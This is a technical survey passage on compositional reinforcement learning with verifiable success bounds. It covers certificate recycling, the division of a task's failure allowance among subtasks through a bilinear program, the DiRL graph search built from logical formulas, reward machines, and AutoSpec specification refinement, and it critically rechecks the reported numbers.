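A success bound applies only to the environment in which it was established. If a pillar appears in a doorway, a policy with a bound of 0.99 may succeed with probability 0, even though its interface has not changed. A bound can also stop holding if the policy keeps learning after it is tested.

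Separate subsystems limit the damage, because a change in one room need not affect the policies that stay away from it. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, turn this into a calculation. They consider a warehouse robot in a grid of nine rooms, with a separate neural policy for each permitted move between neighbouring rooms. Each policy comes with a certificate, a function C that gives every state a non-negative number and proves a success bound ρ. The certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

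- C is at most 1 in every starting state.
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, C falls on average at each step, except where it is already at least 1/(1 − ρ).

If a non-negative quantity falls on average and starts at no more than 1, it reaches a level K with probability at most 1/K. With K = 1/(1 − ρ), the robot reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − ρ. If it avoids the unsafe states, it reaches the target, because C cannot keep falling forever.

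Now suppose that the environment changes in a known region, but nobody knows how. Lutz and colleagues allow for the worst by treating every visit to the region as a failure. Let m be the lowest value of C in the region (strictly, its greatest lower bound). If m is at least 1, the new bound is

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

If m is less than 1, the old certificate proves nothing about the changed system. For the policy that moves from room 4 to room 5, the original bound is 0.88. When room 2 changes, the bound falls to 0.70, which corresponds to an m of about 3.3. The new bound already covers wall collisions as well as visits to room 2, since C is at least m in both places.

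The planned route from room 0 to room 8 ran through room 2, and its certified bound fell to zero. Lutz and colleagues recalculated the bound for every policy and searched again for the best route, which ran through rooms 3, 4 and 7 and had a certified success probability of at least 0.33, however the robot behaves in room 2. That bound is too low for most purposes, but finding the new route required no new training. Lutz and colleagues report that their calculation is about a thousand times faster than producing a new certificate from scratch, which took about 15 minutes on average for each policy and each changed room.

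Averaged over seven possible changed rooms, the recalculated bounds guaranteed 0.38 for the whole route. Creating new certificates from scratch gave 0.20. Refining the old certificates gave 0.42 but is much slower than recalculating the bounds. The method depends on knowing where the change is. If a floor becomes slippery and nobody notices, the high-level model will keep using the old bounds.

### When a subsystem misses its specification

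The theorem guarantees that if every subsystem meets its specification, the whole system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. The converse does not hold, because the whole system may still meet the task specification when one subsystem misses its own.

A system can meet the task specification even when one subsystem misses its subtask specification, if the system has another route. In the grid labyrinth, the subsystem for the upper lava room never reached its initial requirement of 0.97, but the system met the task specification by taking the detour.

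If one subsystem misses its specification, the task may still be guaranteed because other subsystems on the same route exceed theirs. Suppose a task must succeed with probability at least 0.95, and the designer requires 0.975 from each of two subsystems. If one reaches only 0.96 but the other reaches 0.995, their product is about 0.955, so the same theorem still guarantees the task once the designer enters the new bounds.

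The robot may also never start in the state where the subsystem is weak. The subsystem in the earlier example succeeds with probability 1 from x and 0.5 from y, so it fails any specification with a bound above 0.5. But if the previous policy always finishes at x, the subsystem succeeds with probability 1. No choice of bounds in the high-level model reveals this, because the interface contains no information about which exit state the previous policy tends to reach.

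A missing proof does not necessarily mean that the system is less reliable. Lutz and colleagues remark that, in the warehouse, an obstacle in room 2 does not interfere with the move from room 4 to room 5. The certificate for 0.88 still becomes invalid because some states in room 2 have values of C that are too low, though the robot may be exactly as reliable as before.

To show that the policies cannot do the task, a designer needs an upper bound on their real success probability. The designer can get one from the model by replacing each pᵢ with the subsystem's highest success probability from any entry state and reversing the inequalities in the induction. If A succeeds with probability 0.97 from its only entry state and B succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 1, depending on its entry state, the pair succeeds with probability between 0.485 and 0.97. Whether the pair meets a required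 probability of 0.95 depends on where A finishes. A more detailed interface could narrow the range.

A similar question remains open for the image-based labyrinth. The model predicted that the route through the lava would succeed with probability 0.91, and the algorithm of Neary and colleagues abandoned it for the detour. The theorem alone does not rule out that the lava route could have reached 0.95. But in the grid experiment with exact positions, the whole system's measured success rates stayed close to the model's predictions throughout training. If that also held with images, the lava route would probably have fallen short of 0.95.

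## Dividing the required success probability among the subtasks

With the theorem, a designer can check whether a set of success bounds is high enough for the whole task. Before training, however, the designer has only the 0.95 in the task specification and has to decide how much to require of each subsystem. If the bounds are too low, the task can fall short even when every subsystem meets its own bound. The designer wastes training time by setting them higher than the task needs.

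### A chain by hand

Suppose the task has a single route of four subsystems, like the one through the lava. The high-level model's success probability is then the product of the four bounds. If all four bounds equal p, then p⁴ ≥ 0.95, so p must be at least about 0.9873.

The designer can also bound the chain's failure probability by adding the subsystems' failure allowances, where subsystem i has allowance δᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The chain fails only if at least one subsystem fails, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The chain therefore fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄. Dividing a total allowance of 0.05 equally gives each subsystem 0.0125, so each must succeed with probability at least 0.9875.

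Four bounds of 0.9875 multiply to about 0.9509, so the additive rule requires slightly more of each subtask than necessary. The excess grows with the allowed failure probability. For a target of 0.5, the product rule gives 0.841 and the additive rule 0.875. The advantage of the additive rule is that the designer can divide the allowed failure probability by subtraction. If a difficult room is given 0.03 of the total 0.05, 0.02 is left for the other three.

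Long chains need very reliable subsystems under either rule. Each subsystem needs a success probability of about 0.99 in a chain of five, and about 0.9995, or one failure in 2,000 runs, in a chain of a hundred.

### The bilinear program

The labyrinth has more than one route. The best route depends on how reliable the subsystems can be, and how reliable they have to be depends on the route. Neary and colleagues therefore choose the route and the bounds together, by solving one optimisation problem on the high-level model. It has two kinds of unknowns:

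- pᵢ, the success bound of subsystem i;
- x(g, i), the expected number of times that subsystem i runs from group g during one attempt at the task.

The problem is to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ

subject to

Σᵢ x(g, i) = b(g) + Σ x(g′, j) pⱼ for every group g except the goal and the failure state, where the right-hand sum covers every subsystem j and starting group g′ for which g is the successor;

Σ x(g′, j) pⱼ ≥ 1 − δ, where the sum covers every subsystem j and starting group g′ for which the goal is the successor;

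x(g, i) ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1.

The equation for each group g is the flow constraint, which sets departures equal to arrivals. Its left side sums the expected runs of all the subsystems that may start in g, which gives the expected number of times the meta-policy makes a choice there. The term b(g) on the right is 1 for the group that contains the initial state and 0 for every other group. The remaining terms count arrivals from elsewhere. If subsystem j runs x(g′, j) times on average and succeeds with probability pⱼ each time, it brings the robot to g an average of x(g′, j) pⱼ times. Failed runs add no arrivals, because the robot never leaves the failure state.

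The inequality with 1 − δ is the target constraint. Its left side is the expected number of arrivals at the goal. An attempt ends when the robot arrives, so there is at most one arrival, and the expected number equals the probability of arriving. In the labyrinth, this probability must be at least 0.95.

For a single route of four subsystems, the flow constraints give x = 1 for the first subsystem and x = p₁, p₁p₂ and p₁p₂p₃ for the next three. The target constraint becomes p₁p₂p₃p₄ ≥ 0.95, which is the product rule.

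The additive rule comes from the same variables. An attempt can fail only once, so its failure probability is the sum of x(g, i)(1 − pᵢ) over all groups and subsystems. If a route uses each subsystem at most once, no x is greater than 1, so the failure probability is at most the sum of the failure allowances. If the meta-policy sends the robot through the same room twice, that room's x can be close to 2, and its allowance counts twice.

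The solution also gives the meta-policy, which picks subsystem i in group g with probability x(g, i) divided by the sum of x over that group. Randomisation is never necessary, because if a mixture of two routes succeeds with probability at least 0.95, at least one of them does so alone. The designer can then drop the requirements on the other route.

The program is bilinear because it multiplies one set of unknowns by another. If the bounds were fixed, it would be a linear program in x, which is easy to solve. When the bounds and x are both unknown, a solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. Neary and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver, which rewrites the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and finds the global optimum. It repeatedly divides up the possible solutions and discards any part that cannot contain a better one than it already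 has. This search can become slow on large problems, but this program is small because the labyrinth has only twelve subsystems and the 1,600 environment states do not appear in the program.

### Which routes and splits the sum favours

A subsystem that the meta-policy does not use can have a bound of 0, while each one it uses adds nearly 1 to the sum. The sum does not account for how hard a room is to cross. The program therefore picks the lava route, whose four bounds add up to about 3.95, over the detour, whose five add up to about 4.95.

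The sum also barely depends on how a chain's allowance is split. Four equal bounds of 0.9873 add up to 3.949, while three bounds of 1 and one of 0.95 add up to 3.950. Every other split with a product of exactly 0.95 falls between these values, so the even split always has the smallest sum, but by 0.001 at most. The choice matters much more for training, because a bound of 1 requires a policy that never fails. A robot whose actions slip 10% of the time may be unable to cross three rooms without ever failing, and no finite number of test runs could prove that it never fails.

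The sum of the bounds is a poor measure of training effort when probabilities are close to 1. Raising a bound from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much to the sum as raising one from 0.50 to 0.51, but the first change halves the policy's allowed failure rate.

If the designer knows which rooms are hard, there is a better way to split the allowance. Suppose that halving subsystem i's failure rate always takes wᵢ units of training. Under the additive rule, the cheapest way to divide a total allowance of δ among n subsystems is in proportion to these costs:

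δᵢ = δ wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

If one lava room needs five times as much training as each of the other three rooms, it gets five eighths of the 0.05 allowed failure probability. Its bound is then about 0.969, and each of the others has a bound of about 0.994. Neary and colleagues do not assume that these training amounts are known in advance. Their algorithm trains the subsystems and adjusts the bounds based on the results.

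### Alternating between solving and training

The algorithm starts with an estimated success probability of 0 for every subsystem. It then repeats the following steps, with the numbers used for the grid labyrinth:

1. Solve the bilinear program. If it has no solution, stop.
2. Choose the subsystem whose estimate is furthest below its bound.
3. Train that subsystem for 50,000 steps, starting each episode in a random entry state.
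4. Run the new policy 300 times and use the fraction of successes as the new estimate.
5. Make the estimate a lower limit on the subsystem's bound in later solutions.
6. If the subsystem has used its whole training budget of 500,000 steps, make the estimate an upper limit too.
7. Find the meta-policy with the highest success probability under the current estimates. If that probability is above 0.95, stop.

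The lower limits let the program require less of hard subsystems when easy ones do better than required. On a route of four subsystems, the program begins by requiring 0.9873 from each. If one of them then succeeds in all its test runs, its lower limit rises to 1, and the other three need only 0.9830. If another also reaches 1, the remaining two need 0.9747 each. Suppose one of these two has reached 0.95 and the other only 0.60. The one at 0.60 has the larger shortfall, so it gets every round of training until it catches up or its budget runs out.

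After training begins, Neary and colleagues minimise the sum of the differences between the bounds and the estimates, instead of the sum of the bounds. The estimates are constants while the solver runs, so this change alone does not affect the solution. The lower limits do affect it, because a trained subsystem now adds at least its estimate to the sum of the bounds, whether or not the route uses it. The program therefore minimises the total shortfall along the route.

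As a result, the algorithm is slow to abandon a route. Once the policy for a lava room succeeds 88% of the time and the rest of its route is nearly ready, the route needs a total improvement of about 0.1, whereas an untrained detour of five subsystems needs nearly 5. The program therefore keeps choosing the lava route until an upper limit rules it out, and the training budget determines when that happens. The algorithm may abandon a policy that is still improving if the budget is small, or waste training on one that has stopped improving if it is large.

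Checking whether the program has a solution is much easier than finding the best one. Raising a bound never lowers the model's success probability, so the check only requires setting every bound to its upper limit, or to 1 if it has none, and finding the best route. If that route succeeds with probability below 0.95, no division of the allowance will work.

The algorithm always stops because each subsystem can have at most ten rounds of training. Twelve subsystems can therefore use at most six million steps. If the budgets run out without success, Neary and colleagues suggest lowering δ, allowing more training, or dividing the task into more subtasks.

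Their advice on δ is backwards, and the conference paper has the same wording. Since δ is the allowed failure probability, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.03 would raise the required success probability from 0.95 to 0.97. To relax the target, the designer has to raise δ. If the best route succeeds with probability at most 0.91, for example, δ must be at least 0.09. Dividing the task further may not help either. Smaller subtasks may be easier to learn, but a longer chain needs a stricter bound on each one, and splitting a room in two cannot improve the best possible chance of crossing it in the same time.

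The stopping rule also gives the algorithm many chances to stop on a score that is too high by luck, because it tests a policy after every round and stops as soon as the combined estimate passes 0.95. An inflated score also reduces the lower limits that the program sets for the other subsystems. A designer can correct for this by running fresh tests on every subsystem in the final route after training stops.

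### What happened in the labyrinth

In the grid labyrinth, where the chance of a slip is 10%, the algorithm began with the lava route, which the sum of bounds favours. The bounds at two points in training show how it changed its plan.

| Subsystems | Used for | Bound after 600,000 steps | Bound after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lava route | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Lava route, upper lava room | 0.97 | 0.88 |
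| 5 and 9 | Lava route | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 | Detour | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 11 | Detour | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6 and 7 | Neither route | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After 600,000 steps, the four bounds on the lava route appear to multiply to only 0.941, probably because of rounding. If subsystems 5 and 9 had succeeded in all their test runs, the program would have required 0.9747 from each of the other two, which rounds to 0.97. The 0.57 for subsystem 11 is presumably an early test estimate that remained as a lower limit, since the lava route does not use that subsystem.

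The subsystem for the upper lava room used up its training budget after the whole system had trained for 800,000 steps, 500,000 of them on that subsystem. Its estimated success probability was 0.88. The algorithm treated this as an upper limit, so the lava route could not reach 0.95 even if its other three subsystems were perfect. The program switched to the detour and required about 0.99 from each of its five subsystems, which matches an even split. The algorithm then trained those five until the predicted success probability passed 0.95. It never trained the subsystems that neither route needed.

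A complete run took about 1.5 million training steps and 25 minutes on a laptop. More than half of those steps came before the switch, and the two routes share no subsystems. A designer who had guessed that lava rooms are hard could have avoided most of that training by starting with the detour.

Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and all ten systems met the task specification by 1.4 million steps. The intermediate results varied much more. In some runs, the policy for the upper lava room learned to cross it about 80% of the time, and in others it never learned to cross. The final result was consistent because every run could use the detour instead.

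Neary and colleagues attribute the 0.88 to the slips and write that the subsystem could not have met its specification however long it trained. Their image-based experiment makes this doubtful, because the policy for the same room reached 0.94 there while receiving only a picture of its surroundings. If the slips were the same, a policy that receives its exact position and direction should be able to do at least as well, because these determine the picture. The upper limit of 0.88 is therefore what one training run achieved within its budget, and a higher success probability may be possible in this room.

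In the image-based experiment, the algorithm again changed to the detour when the lava subsystem's budget ran out, but the decision was closer. The upper limit of 0.94 was 0.01 below the target for the whole route, a difference within the error of a 300-run test. But even a true value of 0.95 would have required perfect performance in every other room to meet the target.

In the rolling-ball experiment, each subsystem had a budget of 250,000 steps. The algorithm again tried the lava route first and then switched to the detour. A complete run used about 800,000 steps and took an hour, although the system met its specification after 450,000.

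### Carrying bounds over to new labyrinths

When Neary and colleagues moved policies among their four rolling-ball labyrinths, they used the same program with the old estimates as limits. If the two policies reused in the second labyrinth each had an estimated success probability of 0.99, the new policy would need 0.95 / 0.99², or about 0.969. The sum of shortfalls favours reuse, because a subsystem that already meets its bound adds nothing to it. In the fourth labyrinth, the program found a route with no shortfall.

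Reuse is harder when the old policies barely meet the current target. Three subsystems that each succeed with probability 0.983 together meet a target of 0.95, so the algorithm would stop training them. If a new labyrinth with the same target needs all three and a fourth, the fourth would have to be perfect, or the old ones would need more training. A designer who expects to reuse policies should therefore set stricter bounds than the current task requires.

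### The comparison with a monolithic policy

The grid system trained for fewer than two million steps, compared with roughly thirty million for the monolithic policy, but its total excludes test runs. At 50,000 steps per round, 1.5 million training steps amount to thirty rounds, with 9,000 test runs in all. Even if each test run took 100 steps, the total would be only 2.4 million, so the tests do not explain the difference.

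A likelier explanation is that only the compositional system received the entry and exit sets, which is why Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair. A fairer test would give the monolithic policy the same information, perhaps as a small reward at each doorway on the route.

### Use on a ground robot

Later work also gives each subtask its own required success probability. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts* does so for teams of agents. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) applied the bilinear program to a Warthog, a wheeled outdoor robot. The robot had to reach a goal with probability at least 0.95 and could pass a building on either side. There were ten possible subtasks, each defined by a position and heading at its start and end. A subtask could begin up to 3 metres from its starting point but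 had to finish within 1 metre of its end point, so each entry set was larger than the exit set that led into it.

They trained each policy for one million steps in a fast simulator that assumed perfect knowledge of the robot's position, and then tested it 100 times there. The chosen route used six subtasks:

| Subtask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
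| Required success | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Only the policy for subtask 4 fell short of its required success probability, so the algorithm trained only that policy further, raising its estimated probability from 0.90 to 1.00. Neary and colleagues concluded that the whole system would meet its task specification.

The required values in the table do not support that conclusion. They multiply to about 0.90, and rounding cannot explain the difference from 0.95. With bounds of 0.98 and 0.97 on subtasks 1 and 5, subtask 4 would have needed more than 0.999. The final estimates meet the overall requirement because the retrained policy scored 1.00, which brings their product to about 0.951. This exceeds 0.95 by less than 0.001, which is far smaller than the error of a 100-run test.

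The researchers then put a barricade in the robot's path and added it to the simulator. The estimated success probability for subtask 2 fell to 0 and did not recover within the training budget. With that probability capped at 0, the program sent the robot around the other side of the building. The new route kept the policies for subtasks 0 and 5 and needed four others, which the algorithm trained until they met their bounds. The system then succeeded five times in a row in a more detailed simulator that ran the robot's real control software.

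The new route failed on the real robot. The policy for subtask 8 never turned far enough to reach its required heading, probably because the simulator did not accurately reproduce turning on loose gravel. The bound for that subtask was valid only for the simulator, and the program included no information about the gravel.

The failure affected only one subtask, so the researchers changed the headings at its start and end to make the turns gentler. This also changed the exit set of subtask 7 and the entry set of subtask 9, so they had to retrain the policies for all three subtasks. They left the other policies unchanged, and the robot then completed the task consistently.

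## Deriving subtasks from a logical specification

In Neary and colleagues' method, a designer first chooses the entry and exit sets. If the designer can write the task as a logical formula, an algorithm can derive these sets from the formula. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents one such algorithm, DiRL, which turns the formula into a graph of subtasks and trains one policy for each edge.

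### Writing the task as a formula

Take the task "visit A or B, then C, always avoiding the lava", where A, B and C are regions of a building. DiRL accepts formulas in a language called SPECTRL, which has four constructions:

- *achieve b*: the robot at some point reaches a state in which b holds;
- *φ ensuring b*: the run satisfies φ, and b holds in every state along the way;
- *φ₁; φ₂*: the run splits into two parts, of which the first satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂;
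- *φ₁ or φ₂*: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

Here b is a predicate, a true-or-false test on a single state, such as "within one metre of the centre of A". The example becomes

((achieve A or achieve B); achieve C) ensuring no lava.

Moving the brackets would change the task. If "ensuring no lava" applied only to "achieve C", the robot could cross lava on its way to A. If the inner brackets enclosed "achieve B; achieve C", the robot could finish the task by reaching A alone.

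### From the formula to a graph

Each vertex of the graph is a region of states. Each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while a safety condition holds. Every construction in the language has its own rule for building the graph, and the example uses all four:

1. "Achieve A" gives a start vertex, a vertex for A and an edge between them. "Achieve B" and "achieve C" give similar graphs.
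2. "Or" merges the start vertices of the first two graphs. The robot can now go from the start to A or from the start to B, and either one finishes this part of the task.
3. The semicolon removes the start vertex of the graph for C and draws edges to C from A and from B.
4. "Ensuring" attaches the condition "no lava" to every edge and removes any lava states from A, B and C.

The finished graph has four edges, and each edge supplies most of a subtask specification.

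| Edge | Entry set | Exit set |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | Initial states | A |
| Start → B | Initial states | B |
| A → C | A | C |
| B → C | B | C |

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows a path through the graph from the start to a final vertex and respects the condition on each edge. They also prove that the graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. The example's graph has four vertices, within the limit of seven set by its six operators (three uses of "achieve", one "or", one semicolon and one "ensuring").

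The graph stays small partly because the language is limited. It has no loops, so it cannot express an endless patrol. A formula that requires two subtasks in either order must list both orders, so a formula for a robot that has to visit five places in any order would need to cover all 120 sequences.

Neighbouring edges fit together automatically, because the exit set of Start → A is the same region as the entry set of A → C. But the whole collection may not be composable, because if A and B partly overlap, the exit set of Start → A lies partly inside the entry set of B → C. DiRL allows this because it runs its policies in a fixed order, always following Start → A with A → C. To use Neary and colleagues' high-level model, the designer would have to remove the overlap from one of the regions.

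The formula contains no time limits or success bounds, so the designer has to add them. If the whole task must succeed with probability at least 0.95 and the route has two edges, an even split requires each edge to succeed with probability about 0.975. The subtask specification for A → C then requires the subsystem to reach C from every state in A within T steps, without touching lava, with probability at least 0.975.

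The designer also has to supply the predicates. DiRL assumes that it can evaluate every predicate correctly in every state. If the test for "no lava" misses a patch of lava, the theorem about the graph still holds, but a robot that satisfies the formula may enter the lava.

### Searching the graph while training

The formula does not show which route is better. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot in the bottom-left room of nine must visit the top-left or bottom-right corner and then the top-right corner. An obstacle makes the top-left corner harder to reach, but walls block the direct way from the bottom-right corner to the top-right one, so a robot that chooses the easier first corner gets stuck.

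DiRL finds the better route by giving each edge e a cost,

c(e) = −log P(e),

where P(e) is the probability that the edge's policy reaches its exit set safely. Adding the costs along a route gives the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the cheapest route is the most likely to succeed. For probabilities close to 1, the cost is almost the same as the failure allowance 1 − p in the additive rule.

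Suppose that, after training, the four policies would have these success probabilities:

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Start → B | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| A → C | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| B → C | 0.95 | 0.051 |

DiRL doesn't know these numbers in advance. It uses a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by processing vertices in order of their distance from the start, and trains a policy only when the search needs its cost:

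1. It trains Start → A and Start → B. A is now the nearest unprocessed vertex, at a cost of 0.020.
2. It runs the policy for Start → A, collects the states in which the robot arrives in A, and trains A → C from those states. The route to C through A costs 0.531.
3. The nearest unprocessed vertex is now B, at 0.105. DiRL collects the arrival states in B and trains B → C from them. The route to C through B costs 0.157.
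4. C is now the nearest unprocessed vertex, and it is final. DiRL stops and returns the route through B, which succeeds with probability 0.855.

If A → C had succeeded with probability 0.95, the route through A would have had a length of 0.071. C would then have been nearer than B, and DiRL would have stopped without training B → C. It would not have missed a better route, because the route through A would succeed with probability 0.931, while a route that begins with a 0.90 edge can succeed with probability at most 0.90.

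### Why the order of training matters

Neary and colleagues start each training episode in a random entry state, so they can train the subsystems in any order. DiRL can't train A → C until the policy for Start → A is finished, because that policy determines the start states.

Suppose A is a large room and the policy for Start → A always enters it by the north door. The policy for A → C is then trained only from the north door, and its success probability applies only to starts from there. If an engineer retrains the first policy and the robot starts arriving by the south door, the old success probability for A → C no longer applies, so the engineer has to measure it again and perhaps retrain the second policy. DiRL avoids training on entry states that the robot never visits, but a success probability for one predecessor's arrival states is a weaker guarantee than a bound for the worst entry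 state.

This dependence can also lead the search to choose a worse route. Suppose two routes lead into a region M. The first reaches M with probability 0.99 but arrives on the wrong side, and from there the robot reaches C with probability only 0.50. The second reaches M with probability 0.95 and arrives where the robot can reach C with probability 0.98. The overall probability of reaching C is 0.495 by the first route and 0.931 by the second. DiRL would choose the first route because it is more likely to reach M, and would train M → C only from the side where that route arrives. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the best route only if edge weights are fixed, and Jothimurugan and colleagues describe their version as an effective heuristic. The problem can't occur in the example with A, B and C, where only one edge leads into each region that the robot has to leave.

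DiRL needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited. Without one, the trainer can run the earlier policies from the beginning and continue from wherever the robot ends up, but this wastes every attempt that fails on the way. DiRL also uses one fixed sequence of edges, so it cannot send the robot to different next regions depending on where in A the robot arrived, even if the best plan would do so.

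### The guarantee for a route

For a route ρ with total cost c(ρ), Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that

P(the run satisfies the formula) ≥ exp(−c(ρ)).

For the route through B, the right side is exp(−0.157), or about 0.855. The first policy reaches B with probability 0.90. The second policy's success probability of 0.95 was measured on the same distribution of states in which these successful runs arrive in B, so the robot completes both edges with probability 0.90 × 0.95. The result is an inequality because a run can also satisfy the formula by accident, for example if the robot misses B but wanders through A and then C.

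Averaging over entry states is unsafe in Neary and colleagues' theorem because the previous policy might reach the worst ones most often. DiRL can average safely because it uses the states that the preceding policy actually reaches. However, the theorem is about the true probabilities, which DiRL only estimates from sample runs. DiRL does not prove anything about the edge policies themselves.

DiRL also has no required probability of success. If the task requires 0.95 and the best route achieves 0.855, DiRL returns that route without identifying which policy to improve. A designer could take the graph from DiRL and use Neary and colleagues' algorithm to set the bounds and direct further training, as long as the new tests covered every entry state.

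### What DiRL achieved

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on a robot that moves through sixteen rooms. They built the tasks from segments, in each of which the robot has to reach the diagonally opposite room through either of the two other corners while avoiding obstacles. A segment has the same shape as the example with A, B and C, and its graph has four edges. They tested half a segment and chains of one to four segments, whose graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and they varied the training for each edge from 6,000 to 72,000 episodes.

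DiRL learned all five tasks, and none of the other methods learned any task longer than one segment. The number of training steps DiRL needed for a given success probability grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, even though longer routes require more reliable policies. For an overall success probability of 0.8, each of the two policies on a one-segment route must succeed with probability about 0.894, and each of the eight on a four-segment route with probability about 0.973.

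The highest success probability in this comparison of training steps was 0.8. A target of 0.95 over eight edges would require each policy to succeed with a probability of about 0.994. The robot also moved without random slips, so only its starting position varied. The experiment is good evidence that planning over the graph makes long tasks learnable, but weaker evidence that the method can meet a strict requirement.

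One of the other methods, R-AVI, was given the same regions and graph as DiRL, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing Neary and colleagues' system with a monolithic policy. R-AVI also plans over the graph, but it retrains every policy several times as the start states change, while DiRL trains each one at most once. Jothimurugan and colleagues think the retraining is why R-AVI failed on the longer tasks.

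They also used a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a block and carry it to a goal. The formula is a sequence of four steps: get near the block, hold it, lift it and bring it to the goal. DiRL learned this task and two variants, including one with a choice between two pairs of goals. The predicate for "near the block" requires the gripper to be wide open, aligned with the block and slightly above it, all within a numerical tolerance. DiRL works out how the regions connect, but a person still has to describe each region well enough for the next policy to start from it.

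### Reward machines

Reward machines, an earlier method, also show the learner the stages of a task but do not give each stage its own requirement. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton that changes state when certain events occur and outputs rewards as it does so. For the task with A, B and C, it needs four states: nothing visited, A or B visited, done, and failed. It outputs a reward of 1 when the robot finishes and 0 otherwise. Visiting A or B leads to the same state because the rest of the task is the same after either one.

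The QRM algorithm learns a separate value function for each automaton state. A value function estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action. QRM updates all of these functions after every step the robot takes. If the robot enters C before visiting A or B, it makes no progress on the task, but QRM still uses the step to learn how to reach C in the second stage.

The value of finishing one stage includes the value of starting the next one from the state where the robot ends up. In the earlier example of two rooms joined by a doorway, the policy for the upper room would learn to finish facing down, because the lower room's policy does better when the robot starts that way. Methods that train each stage only to reach its own subgoal may not learn this behavior. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy when the states and actions are few enough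 to list in a table and training continues indefinitely.

But this makes it impossible to specify and test the stages separately. If the lower room changes, the best way to cross the upper room may change too. The values also don't give the success probability of any one stage. Even without discounting, the value at the start of the task is only the probability of completing all the stages. As with a monolithic policy, an engineer can't tell from it which stage fails most often. Reward machines can contain loops, which is a clear advantage over DiRL's graphs. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples rewards the robot for patrolling four locations in order.

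In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) extract more information from the automaton. For each automaton state, they find the transitions after which the task can no longer succeed, and require the robot to avoid whatever triggers them. The remaining transitions show which goals would advance the task. In the example, the first stage has the goals A and B, the second has the goal C, and the robot must avoid lava in both. The method also works when the forbidden region changes between stages. A standard software library translates the logic into an automaton, but at run time the robot's safety depends on a neural network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation. One policy handles every stage, with the current goals as part of its input, so there are again no separate subsystems to test.

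*TGPO* (2025) addresses the missing time limits by using signal temporal logic, in which a formula can set time windows, such as "reach A between steps 10 and 20". It splits a formula into subtasks that each require a condition to be true either at a particular time or throughout an interval. The method does not cover formulas with "or", so a designer would have to treat "A then C" and "B then C" as two tasks and choose between them.

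### Refining a formula that is too coarse

A correct formula can still produce subtasks that no policy can learn. Suppose region A includes a pit with no way out. A robot that falls into the pit has completed Start → A but can never complete A → C.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, try to repair such formulas automatically. Their system, AutoSpec, runs a learning algorithm such as DiRL and looks for edges whose policies succeed less often than a chosen threshold. For each one, it tries up to four changes:

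1. Reduce the exit set to the area that earlier runs actually reached, and forbid the area where runs became unsafe.
2. Add a waypoint near the middle of the successful runs.
3. Find a boundary that separates the entry states from which runs succeeded from those from which they failed, and keep only the successful side.
4. Add a detour through another region that already has an edge to the same target.

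For the pit, the third change would remove the failing part of A. The smaller region becomes both the entry set of A → C and the exit set that the Start → A policy has to reach, which makes A → C easier but may make Start → A harder. A designer could make the same repair by hand, as in the two-room example. AutoSpec tests only the changed edge against the threshold before accepting the change, and then retrains the policies.

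Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. This holds for the first three changes because they only shrink regions or add a place to visit. It also holds for a detour, which has to respect the original edge's safety condition the whole way. For example, a robot that goes from A to C by way of B without touching lava has still done the original task of getting from A to C without touching lava.

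The proof does not depend on the quality of the sample runs. Poor data can make the new task harder or impossible, for example if the newly forbidden area covers the only doorway, but any run that satisfies the new task also satisfies the original formula. The proof does rely on the original predicates. It also does not establish how often the robot will succeed, which AutoSpec estimates from 1,000 runs of each policy.

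In small tests with nine rooms, each designed around one kind of fault, the changes helped considerably:

| Fault | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Reduce the exit set | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Forbid the passage | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some entry states | Reduce the entry set | 40% | 80% |

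The published procedure accepts a change only if the new policy exceeds the threshold, which was 99% in all the experiments. None of the final figures reaches 99%, so the experiments probably used a looser rule.

In a harder test, the researchers randomly placed the regions and doors in a building of 100 rooms. DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the success rate was about 60% according to the main text and about 50% according to the appendix. The two also differ on the most difficult subtasks. The main text gives success rates above 90% after refinement, while the appendix gives 50–70% for the main bottleneck. By either account, the refined system is much better than the original but far below a requirement of 0.95. The extra training took little time, raising the average from about 240 seconds to 390.

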